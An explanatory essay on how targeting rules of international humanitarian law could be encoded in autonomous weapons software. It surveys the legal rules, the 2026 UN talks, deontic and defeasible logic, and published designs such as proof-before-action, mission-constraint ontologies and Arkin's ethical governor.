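# Encoding absolute prohibitions, rights and guilty states of mind in autonomous weapons

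## The rules of war and the kinds of constraint they contain

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. International humanitarian law (IHL) governs the conduct of armed conflict. Its main written sources are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols. Additional Protocol I of 1977 contains most of the rules on choosing and attacking targets in wars between states. Customary law, which is unwritten and develops from the settled practice of states, contains many of the same rules and also binds states that never joined the Protocol, including the United States, Israel and Türkiye.

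Some rules of war forbid an attack outright. Others forbid it unless certain conditions hold, and under a few, whether an attack is a violation depends on what the attacker intended or knew. The builders of an autonomous weapon have to decide which rules its software will apply and in what form, and which to leave to the people who deploy it.

States have argued about the definition of an autonomous weapon for over a decade. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, uses nearly the definition given above and identifies what matters in it for lawyers. Such a weapon compares sensor data with preprogrammed target profiles, and its surroundings trigger the attack more than any user command does. The people who configure and launch it therefore do not necessarily know what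 it will strike, where or when. The definition does not require artificial intelligence. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) calls it the standard view and points out that it covers devices armies have had for decades, such as anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines. A landmine cannot apply any legal rule. A constraint can realistically be encoded only in a weapon that can represent several facts about a target and do something other than fire.

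### The truck case

Suppose a military force sends an autonomous weapon to destroy an armed truck. Its operators have set the type of vehicle and the search area, and the weapon chooses the individual vehicle. It finds one beside a house. One person is standing next to the truck and may be a fighter, a civilian, or a fighter who is surrendering. The weapon can strike now, wait, or call off the attack.

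The truck is a lawful target. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I limits attacks on objects to military objectives, which are objects that contribute effectively to military action by their nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. The person's status is harder to determine. A fighter is liable to attack, meaning he has lost his right not to be attacked. A civilian who takes no part in the fighting is a protected person, someone IHL forbids targeting. A fighter who is surrendering is also a protected person, even if he was shooting a minute earlier, because he is *hors de combat* (out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness).

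The weapon's target, though, is the truck. If a civilian dies in the blast, the law classes the death as incidental harm, which is harm that an attack causes to civilians or civilian objects without being directed at them. Different rules govern incidental harm and direct attack, so the answer depends on both who the person is and what the attack is aimed at.

### Absolute and threshold constraints

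In moral philosophy, a deontic constraint is a limit on what an agent may do that holds even when breaking it would produce a better result. The usual example is a surgeon who may not kill a healthy visitor for his organs, even to save five dying patients. An absolute prohibition is a deontic constraint with no exceptions, whatever is at stake. A threshold constraint gives way once enough is at stake, so the surgeon may not kill one person to save five, but perhaps someone may kill one to save a million. Each view has a well-known problem. An absolutist has to accept any catastrophe rather than a single breach, while a defender of thresholds has to say where the threshold lies, and any particular number looks arbitrary.

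The difference matters when someone writes a program. Suppose software scores every option and subtracts 1,000 points from any option that breaks a ban. A banned attack worth 1,001 points can still go ahead. Even if the programmers meant the ban to be absolute, they have written a threshold constraint, because a large enough advantage outweighs any finite penalty (unless the scale of advantage has a ceiling below the penalty). To write an absolute prohibition, they need a filter that removes forbidden options before scoring starts.

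A threshold is also different from an exception. A hospital can lose its protection if soldiers fire on the enemy from it, but this depends on what happens in the hospital, not on how much advantage would come from destroying it. IHL has many exceptions of this kind and very few thresholds.

### The targeting rules by logical form

The rules on targeting take six forms. The articles in the table are those of Additional Protocol I unless it names another treaty.

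| Form | Rules | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Ban without exception | Attacking civilians as such; attacking people *hors de combat*; denying quarter | 51(2); 41; 40 |
| Ban with conditions | Attacking medical units; attacking cultural property | 12 and 13; 53, with the Hague Convention of 1954, Article 4, and its Second Protocol of 1999, Article 6 |
| Weighing | Proportionality | 51(5)(b); 57(2)(a)(iii) |
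| Duty of effort | Feasible precautions | 57(2)(a)(i) and (ii) |
| Default for doubt | Doubt about a person; doubt about an object | 50(1); 52(3) |
| Test of a state of mind | Spreading terror; perfidy; grave breaches | 51(2); 37; 85(3) |

Article 51 makes no exception to its ban on attacking civilians, however large the military gain, so the ban is an absolute prohibition in philosophers' terms. Who it protects can change, however. Under Article 51(3), civilians lose their immunity for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 41(2), a fighter who has surrendered is protected only while he abstains from hostile acts and does not try to escape. A program can state the rule simply as "do not attack if the target is a protected person", but classifying the target is hard, and the classification can go out of date within seconds. Article 41(1) also sets a standard for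 this classification by protecting anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as *hors de combat*. The users of a weapon that cannot detect raised hands are therefore still bound by the rule.

Article 40 bans denying quarter, which means ordering that there shall be no survivors, threatening an enemy with this, or conducting hostilities on this basis. The wrong lies in the policy behind the attacks, so a check on single attacks could miss a breach. For an autonomous weapon, the rule applies to how people configure it and what they send it to do. If they send it against people and it cannot detect surrender, it will go on treating people who surrender as targets.

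**Bans with conditions.** Medical units keep their protection unless someone uses them for acts that harm the enemy and fall outside their humanitarian function. Even then, Article 13 ends the protection only after a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, has gone unheeded. The article also lists acts that do not count as harmful, such as staff carrying light personal weapons to defend themselves and their patients. Besides a label for the building, a program would need a record of what the unit had done, whether anyone had sent a warning, and how long ago.

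The rules on cultural property are the closest IHL comes to a threshold constraint. The Hague Convention of 1954 lets a state waive the protection where military necessity "imperatively requires" it. For states that have joined it, the Second Protocol of 1999 allows a waiver only if the property has become a military objective through its function and no feasible alternative offers a similar advantage. The Protocol also reserves the decision for an officer commanding at least a battalion-sized force, or a smaller one where circumstances leave no other choice. Better software could not satisfy this requirement, because it specifies who must decide.

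Each of these conditional bans is logically equivalent to an absolute ban covering a narrower class of things, such as "medical units that have done nothing harmful or have had no warning". Rewriting a ban this way saves the programmer no work, because the program must still check, for example, what a medical unit has done and whether it was warned.

Proportionality requires weighing, because it forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The program must forecast both quantities and compare them, but the treaty doesn't specify how much advantage justifies a given amount of harm. Compliance depends on what was expected at the time of the decision, so the outcome alone does not show whether an attack was lawful. Proportionality applies only to attacks on lawful targets, and no military advantage makes a direct attack on a civilian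 lawful. A program must therefore check whether the target is lawful separately, since in a single sum a large enough advantage could outweigh the ban on attacking civilians.

The rule covers only civilians and civilian objects. If the person in the truck case is a surrendering fighter, he is not a civilian, and lawyers disagree on whether his death in an attack on the truck counts in the calculation.

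**Duties of effort.** Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm. A program could not check compliance by inspecting the attack alone, because a breach consists of failing to do something else. It would also need a list of the alternatives and some estimate of the benefits and drawbacks of each. In the truck case, one alternative is to wait, which might show whether the person is surrendering but might also let the truck drive off. The word "feasible" is flexible. The protocol on incendiary weapons, which belongs to a separate treaty, defines it as what is practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances of the time, including humanitarian and military considerations.

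**Defaults for doubt.** Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt about whether they are one. Article 52(3) sets a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses. A program therefore needs an "undecided" value, distinct from yes and no, and an instruction for what to do when that value occurs. The treaty gives no figure for how much doubt triggers the default. The presumption about persons covers only civilian status. For a known fighter who may be surrendering, the Article 41 standard applies, which is whether the attacker should have recognised the surrender.

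Some rules depend on a person's state of mind. Article 51(2) forbids violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians, Article 37 defines perfidy by an intent to betray the enemy's confidence, and Article 85(3) makes certain attacks grave breaches only if someone commits them wilfully. Two attacks can look identical to every sensor but differ in the state of mind behind them. To apply such a rule, a program would need to represent the purpose for which people sent the weapon, or its own plan. Whether a plan in software can stand in for an intention is a separate problem.

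### Who holds the duty

All these rules bind states and people. This has been fairly widely accepted in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* reproduces a list of points that the chair of an earlier session thought might win consensus. The first is that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals, "not machines".

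A program can apply a legal test without being bound by the law itself. Tax software calculates what a person owes, but if the figure is wrong, the tax office holds the taxpayer responsible. Similarly, a weapon might check a target against the rule on protected persons and break off the attack if the target is protected, but the commander and the state would still have the duty to obey the rule.

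There is more disagreement about whether the law lets people hand over the test to a machine. Boulanin and colleagues describe two readings of IHL. On the first, IHL regulates only effects, so armed forces may use any combination of people and machines as long as the expected and actual results are lawful. On the second, it also requires humans to make certain evaluations and judgements. They find that IHL does not specify in general what type and degree of human involvement it requires. The dispute seems to matter most for proportionality and precautions. Matching the outline of a truck is a factual task that few would insist on keeping for a person, but deciding that a death would be excessive is a value judgement, which the second reading requires a person to make.

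This is harder because circumstances can change after launch. The commander in the truck case may have judged the attack lawful before anyone stood beside the truck. Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacking side to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The clause does not specify to whom this must become apparent, so it is the most natural place for a check inside the weapon, which may be the only thing near enough to detect the problem. This wording does not make the weapon answerable if the check fails.

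Boulanin and colleagues conclude that people can remain answerable only if users can reliably foresee whether the weapon's effects would break the law, manage its operation so that the effects stay within the law, and trace what it did back to particular human beings. A legal test built into the weapon could help limit its effects, but it could also make the weapon's behaviour harder to foresee if the test depends on a classifier whose errors nobody can predict.

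### The United Nations talks of 2026

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block what all the others want. A Group of Governmental Experts met under the convention for a total of 30 days from 2024 to 2026. Its mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging whether the instrument would be binding.

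The group adopted its final report in the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. UNODA (2026), the United Nations disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the agreed elements at a preparatory meeting the following week, and an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records his summary:

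- a characterization of lethal autonomous weapons;
- an affirmation that IHL applies to them, with related prohibitions and regulations;
- a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law;
- measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life cycle, on the footing that people can understand its use and anticipated effects in different circumstances;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

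The characterization covers any system that can find, choose and attack a target with deadly results without a human operator stepping in. Lundgren and Wood, who quote it, think it far too broad, because a system built to destroy only equipment can also kill when debris falls on an inhabited area. The breadth was deliberate. Another United Nations transcript shows that, before the adoption, the chair put on record that capability is what counts and that the group had considered but not adopted wording about a system's purpose or primary function. He also distinguished a group of targets that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a formation they have identified, from a category within which the system works out which objects to engage. A weapon of the latter kind, such as the one in the truck case, stays within the characterization.

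The final text is weaker than the drafts. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), reports that the text no longer refers to design and development, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and that its scope narrowed from international law as a whole to IHL. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames Russia and the United States, among others. Austria's delegate likewise said at the preparatory meeting that important paragraphs had been lost and that a few delegations had brought changes at the last minute. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States had sought flexibility in the non-binding text, including on human judgement.

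Some of the argument was about single verbs. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September session, the chair explains why he dropped one paragraph. Some delegations had rejected "shall" because it implies treaty language, he says, and "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. Türkiye then stated for the record that "must" in the text only reflects each state's existing obligations, and that by joining the consensus it did not accept the formulations as settled customary law.

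The Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 but did not open treaty negotiations. The Turkish news site Anews reported that the experts are to continue developing an instrument on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons and to recommend its legal form, possibly a binding protocol, in 2028. States agreed to "elaborate" an accord, a word highlighted in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (Associated Press, via WFTV), but did not commit to binding rules.

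Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding treaty. Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries support binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel are among the opponents. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 supporters at the conference, up from the 76 states that Human Rights Watch said in September backed negotiations. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, but this may not mean that all of them support a binding treaty. The Red Cross statement quoted by Anews describes the resolution as a call to negotiate "an instrument", without the word binding.

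Supporters and opponents of further rules for autonomous weapons both take the existing targeting rules as given. Russia told the preparatory meeting that IHL applies fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence and that it sees no convincing case for additional preventive restrictions. It added that such weapons could reduce harm and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The United States also favours national guidelines. Türkiye said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. China and the United Kingdom both asked for a new mandate within the CCW, and neither called for a treaty there. Austria replied that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" would undermine the law, and that another discussion mandate would settle nothing.

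### A ban on the weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which the Geneva Conventions entrust with humanitarian work in war, has proposed the most specific further rules. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for the July draft of the report. The ICRC urged states to keep the draft's prohibition on using lethal autonomous weapons whose effects in attack users cannot anticipate and limit as international humanitarian law requires. It proposed also banning, in all circumstances, the development or use of such weapons if the presence, proximity or contact of a person triggers them, or if their target profile represents persons. It also proposed limiting targets to military objectives by nature, such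 as tanks, warships and military radars.

The ICRC's case against autonomous weapons that target people rests on the practical difficulty of recognising who may lawfully be attacked. It finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians and on wounded, sick or surrendering fighters, or of a denial of quarter. It adds that the weapons might spread to armed groups, criminals and policing, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort. Limiting targets to objects that are military objectives by nature addresses the problem that an object's status can change over time. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians when the weapon arrives in the afternoon, whereas a tank remains a military objective.

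A ban of this sort prohibits states from developing or using certain weapons. A machine that recognised surrender perfectly would still be unlawful if its target profile represented people. The constraints in the table would have to work inside a lawful weapon, each time it meets a possible target. In the truck case, the ban on targeting people does not apply because the weapon's target profile represents a vehicle. The limit to military objectives by nature allows an attack on a truck built for the army and probably rules out one on a farmer's pickup with a machine gun bolted on. If the users can also anticipate and limit the weapon's effects, it meets every part of the proposal, but it still has to strike, wait or turn back when an unidentified person is standing beside its target.

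## Writing prohibitions in deontic logic

A weapon's software cannot apply a treaty article as written. Someone has to restate the article in a form that a program can apply to a particular person or building. Deontic logic suits this task because it adds operators for obligation, permission and prohibition to ordinary formal logic. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright established it as a branch of symbolic logic in 1951. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues mention it in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* as one way to formalise the prohibitions, permissions and obligations in the laws of war.

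### Operators and ideal worlds

The best-known version, standard deontic logic, starts from a single operator, written O. The formula O p means that p is obligatory, where p describes a state of affairs such as "the weapon holds its fire". The other operators are defined using O, ¬ ("not") and ∧ ("and").

| Operator | Meaning | Definition | Where p is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| O p | p is obligatory | (basic) | in every acceptable world |
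| F p | p is forbidden | O ¬p | in no acceptable world |
| P p | p is permitted | ¬O ¬p | in at least one acceptable world |
| Opt p | p is optional | P p ∧ P ¬p | in some acceptable worlds and not in others |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces definitions like these back to William of Ockham and finds them quite explicitly in Leibniz.

Two axioms govern the basic operator. The distribution axiom, O(p → q) → (O p → O q), allows a program to infer that q is obligatory if "p implies q" and p are both obligatory. The no-conflict axiom, O p → ¬O ¬p, means that p and its negation cannot both be obligatory. Because of this axiom, every act is exactly one of obligatory, optional or forbidden. A further rule makes every provable statement obligatory, which is mostly a technical convenience.

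The last column of the table gives the usual interpretation in terms of possible worlds, which are all the ways the world could go. A world is acceptable if everyone in it meets every obligation. An act is obligatory if it happens in every acceptable world and forbidden if it happens in none. Obligations cannot conflict because there must be at least one acceptable world, and if p and ¬p were both obligatory, both would have to be true in it. The actual world need not be acceptable, so a rule still holds when a weapon breaks it.

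### Two rules, line by line

The ban on attacking a person *hors de combat* has no exceptions, and a program could represent it like this:

1. hors(x) means that person x is *hors de combat*.
2. attack(x) means that the weapon makes x the object of attack.
3. For every person x: hors(x) → F attack(x).
4. hors(a), a fact about one particular person, a.
5. F attack(a), from lines 3 and 4.

Line 4 is the hardest to establish in practice because it has to come from sensors. Line 2 also needs care. In the truck case, the weapon aims at the truck, so line 5 does not forbid the strike even if the person beside it is surrendering. Defining attack(x) as "causes the death of x" would forbid all incidental killing of people *hors de combat*, which is stricter than this legal rule.

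The position of the operator in line 3 also matters. If the programmer wrote O(hors(x) → ¬attack(x)) instead, the program could not derive line 5 from line 4. The obligation would apply only to the acceptable worlds, and a person who has surrendered in the actual world might not have surrendered in all of them.

The rule on medical units has a condition with two parts:

1. medical(u) means that u is a medical unit.
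2. hostile(u) means that someone is using u for harmful acts outside its humanitarian function.
3. warned(u) means that the warning required by Article 13 has gone unheeded.
4. For every u: medical(u) ∧ ¬(hostile(u) ∧ warned(u)) → F attack(u).
5. medical(h), hostile(h) and ¬warned(h): soldiers are firing from field hospital h, and nobody has warned them.
6. F attack(h), from lines 4 and 5.

If the soldiers ignore a warning, line 5 changes and the program can no longer derive line 6. This does not make the attack permissible, since the separate rule on proportionality might still forbid it.

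A missing record causes more trouble. Suppose the program has a record of the firing but none of a warning. It cannot prove that the condition for losing protection is unmet, so it cannot derive the ban, even if the hospital is protected. The programmer needs a default that treats a missing record of a warning as no warning, but standard deontic logic has no such defaults.

### Duties that arise after a breach

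The Geneva Conventions require the parties to a conflict to care for the wounded, including people whom they should never have wounded. Suppose a weapon wrongly wounds a surrendering fighter while a medical team is on standby nearby. These four statements could all be true:

1. The weapon ought not to wound him: O ¬wound.
2. It ought to be that, if the weapon does not wound him, the team stays at its post: O(¬wound → stay).
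3. If the weapon wounds him, the team ought to leave its post and treat him: wound → O ¬stay.
4. The weapon wounds him: wound.

Lines 1 and 2 imply O stay by the distribution axiom, and lines 3 and 4 imply O ¬stay. The no-conflict axiom rules out both, so an ordinary sequence of events leads to a contradiction in standard deontic logic.

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle with this structure in 1963, about a man who ought to go and help his neighbours and, if he goes, ought to tell them he is coming. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* has a version with a broken promise and an apology. Logicians call the duty in line 3 a contrary-to-duty obligation, which van der Torre and Tan define as one in force only if someone has violated another obligation.

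Rewording line 2 or line 3 removes the contradiction but makes the reworded line redundant. If line 3 becomes O(wound → ¬stay), it follows from line 1, because no acceptable world contains the wrongful wounding and any sentence beginning "if the weapon wounds him" is trivially true in all of them. From line 1 alone, the program could derive both that the team ought to treat him if he is wounded and that it ought to leave him there. If line 2 becomes ¬wound → O stay, it follows from line 4, because ordinary logic counts a conditional with a false first half as true.

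The usual repair is a new operator, O(q | p), meaning that q is obligatory given p. One early interpretation ranks the worlds from better to worse and makes O(q | p) true if q holds in the best of the worlds where p holds. In the best of the worlds where the man is wounded, the team treats him, so the duty of care is now a separate requirement.

Logicians still disagree about when a program may drop the condition and conclude that q is simply obligatory. Doing so whenever p is true seems natural but is risky, as James Forrester's example of the gentle murderer (1984) shows. If Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. The fact that he will kill her would then imply that he ought to kill her gently, even though he could still refrain. Similarly, a weapon whose plan included an unlawful strike could derive a duty to carry it out with a smaller warhead.

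The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a restricted rule that allows the inference only once p is settled, meaning that nobody can change it. Under this rule, nothing follows about how to carry out the strike before it happens, but the duty to treat the man follows afterwards. The duty to stay at the post also has to lapse when the strike happens, and it does if the logic ranks only the worlds that are still possible. The program therefore has to track time as well as rules.

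### Duties that clash

Suppose the mission order obliges the weapon to destroy a truck and another rule obliges it to hold fire. In standard deontic logic, these obligations, written O strike and O ¬strike, contradict each other. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so the program could prove that it may attack a hospital.

Deleting the no-conflict axiom does not help much, because the remaining rules combine the two duties into a single duty to strike and not strike. Since anything follows from a contradiction, every act then becomes obligatory. A repair must either stop the program from combining duties this way or let it rank them. Lawyers would not see a real conflict in the truck example, because an order cannot make an unlawful attack lawful, but standard deontic logic cannot record that one rule takes priority over another.

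### Exceptions and defeasible rules

Exceptions cause a related problem because, in classical logic, new facts never remove a conclusion. From "attacking a medical unit is forbidden", a program will derive that attacking a particular medical unit is forbidden, even if it later receives evidence that the unit opened fire and ignored a warning. The encoding above avoided this by writing the exception into the rule's condition. This becomes clumsy as exceptions accumulate, and some have exceptions of their own, such as the allowance for medical staff with light personal weapons.

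Defeasible deontic logic leaves the general rule unchanged, adds the exception as a separate rule, and ranks the two. The arrow ⇒ means "normally implies".

- Rule A: medical(u) ⇒ F attack(u)
- Rule B: medical(u), hostile(u), warned(u) ⇒ ¬F attack(u)
- Rule B outranks rule A.

To reach a conclusion, the program looks for a supporting rule whose conditions it has established. It then checks every rule that supports the opposite conclusion. The program draws the original conclusion only if each opposing rule either has a condition that the program cannot establish or is outranked by a rule that supports the original conclusion.

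If soldiers fire from the hospital and nobody has warned them, rule B does not apply and the ban stands. If they ignore a warning, rule B applies, outranks rule A and lifts the ban. If there is no record of a warning, the program cannot establish one of rule B's conditions, so the missing record no longer lifts the ban. A programmer can deal with the armed medical staff without editing rule A or rule B, by adding a rule that armed staff normally indicate hostile use and a higher-ranked rule that light weapons for defence do not.

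The ranking also gives a precise meaning to an absolute prohibition, which is a rule that no other rule may defeat. Take the rule hors(x) ⇒ F attack(x), and suppose that another rule supports lifting the ban in a case where x is *hors de combat*. If the other rule ranks higher, the ban is lifted. If neither outranks the other, the program draws neither conclusion, so the ban fails in that case too. The ban holds only if it ranks higher than the opposing rule. To hold in every case, it must outrank every rule that could oppose it, including any added later. A threshold constraint is the same ban with one higher-ranked rule added, which lifts the ban when the expected advantage exceeds some figure.

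This definition protects only the step from a person's status to the ban, so the rules that determine that status can still be defeated. For example, raised hands normally mean that a fighter is surrendering, but a higher-ranked rule can override that conclusion if he then opens fire, as Article 41(2) provides.

Two absolute prohibitions clash when every available option breaks one of them. Each would have to outrank the other, which is impossible. Bans on attacking rarely clash, because not attacking satisfies all of them. They can clash when it is too late to hold fire, as with a munition already in flight that can reach only two places, both full of surrendering soldiers. They can also clash with a positive duty, as when a weapon has been given an absolute duty to protect a village and can do so only through an attack that another absolute rule forbids.

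When two absolute rules conflict, there is no satisfactory way to program the conflict. If both rules are strict, the program contains a contradiction. If they are defeasible and unranked, they can cancel out, and a weapon programmed to treat any act that isn't forbidden as permitted could then do either. If one outranks the other, the lower one is not absolute. The only complete solution is to ensure that in every situation the weapon can reach, at least one option breaks no absolute rule. The simplest way to do this is to let only bans on attacking be absolute, and to ensure that the attack can be called off for as long as the weapon might meet a protected person.

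### Proof before action

*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes that a robot should perform only actions it can prove permissible in a deontic logic that humans have chosen. The overseers first select an ethical code, which may be utilitarian, Kantian or a mixture. They translate it into logic and add general facts about subjects such as time and events, and specific facts about the robot's surroundings, such as a hospital's floor plan. An automated theorem prover then searches for a proof that the action is permissible. If the prover can't determine whether it is, the robot suspends its behaviour while humans work out the answer.

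Their main argument for this method is that a proof justifies more trust than testing does. Software that passes every trial may still fail on the next case, whereas a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. They also want proofs in a style people can follow, so that overseers can check the reasoning.

The worked example takes place in an intensive care unit with two robots. One looks after a patient on life support and could switch it off to obtain organs for five other people. The other looks after a patient in severe pain and could delay an expensive painkiller to save money. Of four candidate codes, only one guarantees the best outcome, in which neither robot does harm. It obliges the first robot not to end life support and the second not to delay the drug, and the guarantee also depends on the assumption that robots fulfil such obligations. A code that covers only the second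 robot fails because it does not stop the first from switching off the life support.

The example shows that the method can compare codes, but it includes only two possible misdeeds, and the code that passes bans both by name. It also does not cover how a robot would learn the facts. In a weapon, if a classifier mislabeled a surrendering man as still fighting, the prover could produce a valid proof that attacking him was permissible.

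The policies "act only if the act is provably permitted" and "act unless it is provably forbidden" differ when a program can prove neither that an act is permitted nor that it is forbidden. The first policy then rules out the act, and the second allows it. This can happen even though, in standard deontic logic, whatever is not forbidden is permitted.

| What the program can prove | Act only if provably permitted | Act unless provably forbidden |
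|---|---|---|
| The attack is permitted | may strike | may strike |
| The attack is forbidden | holds fire | holds fire |
| Neither | holds fire | may strike |
| Both, because its rules or facts contradict each other | may strike | holds fire |

The third row covers missing information, such as the status of a person beside the truck when the strike's lawfulness depends on it, and running out of time. A prover still searching when the truck drives off has proved nothing, and only the first policy holds fire in that case. The second policy also has a deeper problem, because no program can always establish that a proof does not exist in first-order logic, which has the "for every" used in the rules above.

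The fourth row shows a weakness of proof before action. Since everything follows from a contradiction, a program with inconsistent rules can prove any attack permissible. It should therefore also check for a proof that the attack is prohibited, and hold fire if it finds one.

The first policy has a practical problem. The targeting rules are mostly bans, and no list of bans implies that anything is permitted, so a weapon with only these rules would never strike. Programmers might add "whatever the rules do not forbid is permitted", but if they read this as "whatever the program cannot prove forbidden is permitted", the first policy becomes the second. Encoding the mission order as O strike is also risky, because the no-conflict axiom then yields P strike, regardless of who is standing beside the truck. The permission has to come from a rule that lists everything a lawful attack requires, including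 a judgement on proportionality.

Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not handle situations where someone has already broken a duty, and they use a version of Chisholm's puzzle to show why this matters. They also acknowledge that richer logics make proofs slower to find, but they expected rule sets to contain no more than about four million formulas and thought provers could handle these fast enough. The method also fails if people cannot formulate the ethical code. Bringsjord and colleagues recommend against building robots for life-or-death situations where experts cannot express the governing principles in clear English or another natural language.

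### Constraints in mission orders

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School have concentrated on checking a robot's orders before it departs. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes how they arrived at this approach. In the 1990s, their underwater vehicle Phoenix used first-order logic to imitate a submarine commander's reasoning. This method worked at sea, but they concluded that nobody can in general prove such reasoning correct for a given mission. Its successor, Aries, used a fixed set of mission stages, so they could go through every possible outcome in advance. Neither vehicle had ethical constraints in its software; the researchers added these later. The weapons manufacturer Raytheon funded the 2020 work.

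The constraints are the kind a commander might put in an order. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues give no-fly zones, time limits and required permissions as examples in *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*. A planner writes the order in a structured command language, and software translates it into an ontology, a formal vocabulary of classes and the relations between them. The classes include missions, goals, constraints and vehicles. In *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2017) based the ontology on description logics, a family of logics for reasoning about classes and relations.

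The order is a flow graph. Each node is a goal, such as "search the area", and up to three kinds of arrow lead out of it. The vehicle follows the first if it succeeds, the second if it fails beyond recovery, and the third if it recognises that continuing would violate a constraint. An order for the truck case might lead from "identify the truck" to "request permission to strike" on success and to "return" on failure. If a person who may be surrendering appears, the third arrow might lead to "hold and consult the commander". The graph may contain loops, provided they have time limits.

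This design avoids the paradoxes because it does not use the operators O, P and F. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) consider deontic approaches hard to scale and often entangled in philosophical problems. However, their design leaves the difficult decisions to the person who writes the order. The paper assumes that the mission plan has already resolved any competition between ethical priorities. If a breach would create a new duty, the planner has to foresee this and add a branch.

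Before departure, software checks whether the vehicle can carry out its goals and recognise when it is about to violate a constraint. According to the 2022 paper, the software can also prove that no possible run of the mission breaks a constraint and that at least some runs might achieve the goals. Such proofs are feasible because the number of stages is limited.

The ontology language treats missing information as unknown rather than false, so a restriction meant to catch an omission can instead lead the software to infer that the missing item exists. If every constraint needed a responsible officer and the planner forgot to name one, the software could infer that an unnamed officer existed. It can also infer that two things with different names are the same. Brutzman and colleagues were exploring another language to avoid these problems.

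The 2020 report applies the method to four naval scenarios: recovering a sailor who has fallen overboard, tracking a lifeboat, protecting a merchant ship from pirates, and responding to a decoy. In the decoy scenario, an adversary makes a hospital ship emit the electronic signals of a warship. Under one version of the order, the unmanned vehicles respond at once and attack the hospital ship. Under the other, they must compare the signals with other information about the ship's identity and obtain human authorisation before using lethal force, and they do not attack.

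The comparison illustrates how a reflex can be exploited, but it is weak evidence that the method prevents unlawful attacks in practice, because Brutzman and colleagues wrote both decision flows and the safer one includes a human who can refuse. They claim simulated evidence of correctness for all four missions, but also write that each one still needs demonstrations, including validation with the ontology.

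The proofs also depend on the vehicle recognising an imminent violation. The ontology represents this ability as a property called canIdentify, which links a vehicle to a constraint, but it does not model the conditions that would amount to a violation. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a robot can interpret its situation well enough. If someone declares that a weapon can recognise surrender, the order in the truck case can pass every check, even if the weapon cannot distinguish a person raising their hands from one aiming a rifle.

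## Two published designs for checking an attack before it is carried out

The naval researchers' software checks a mission plan before the vehicle departs. A check can also be built into the weapon and run every time the control software proposes to fire. Two published designs describe such a check in enough detail for a reader to work through it by hand. Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan of the Georgia Institute of Technology presented the first, the ethical governor, in 2009, with funding from the US Army Research Office. *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) presents the second, a set of formulas for the targeting rules. Neither publication describes use in a real weapon.

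### The ethical governor

The governor is named after James Watt's governor for the steam engine, which kept the machine within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan's version sits between a robot's control software and the hardware that carries out its commands, and it checks every proposal to use lethal force. If a proposal fails, the governor blocks it, and in the prototype the robot continues its mission. The governor also reports which constraint the proposal didn't meet, so that the planning software or a human commander can try something else.

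The designers store each rule as a record with several fields. Their published example concerns cultural property.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | A summary of the ban on attacking cultural property |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

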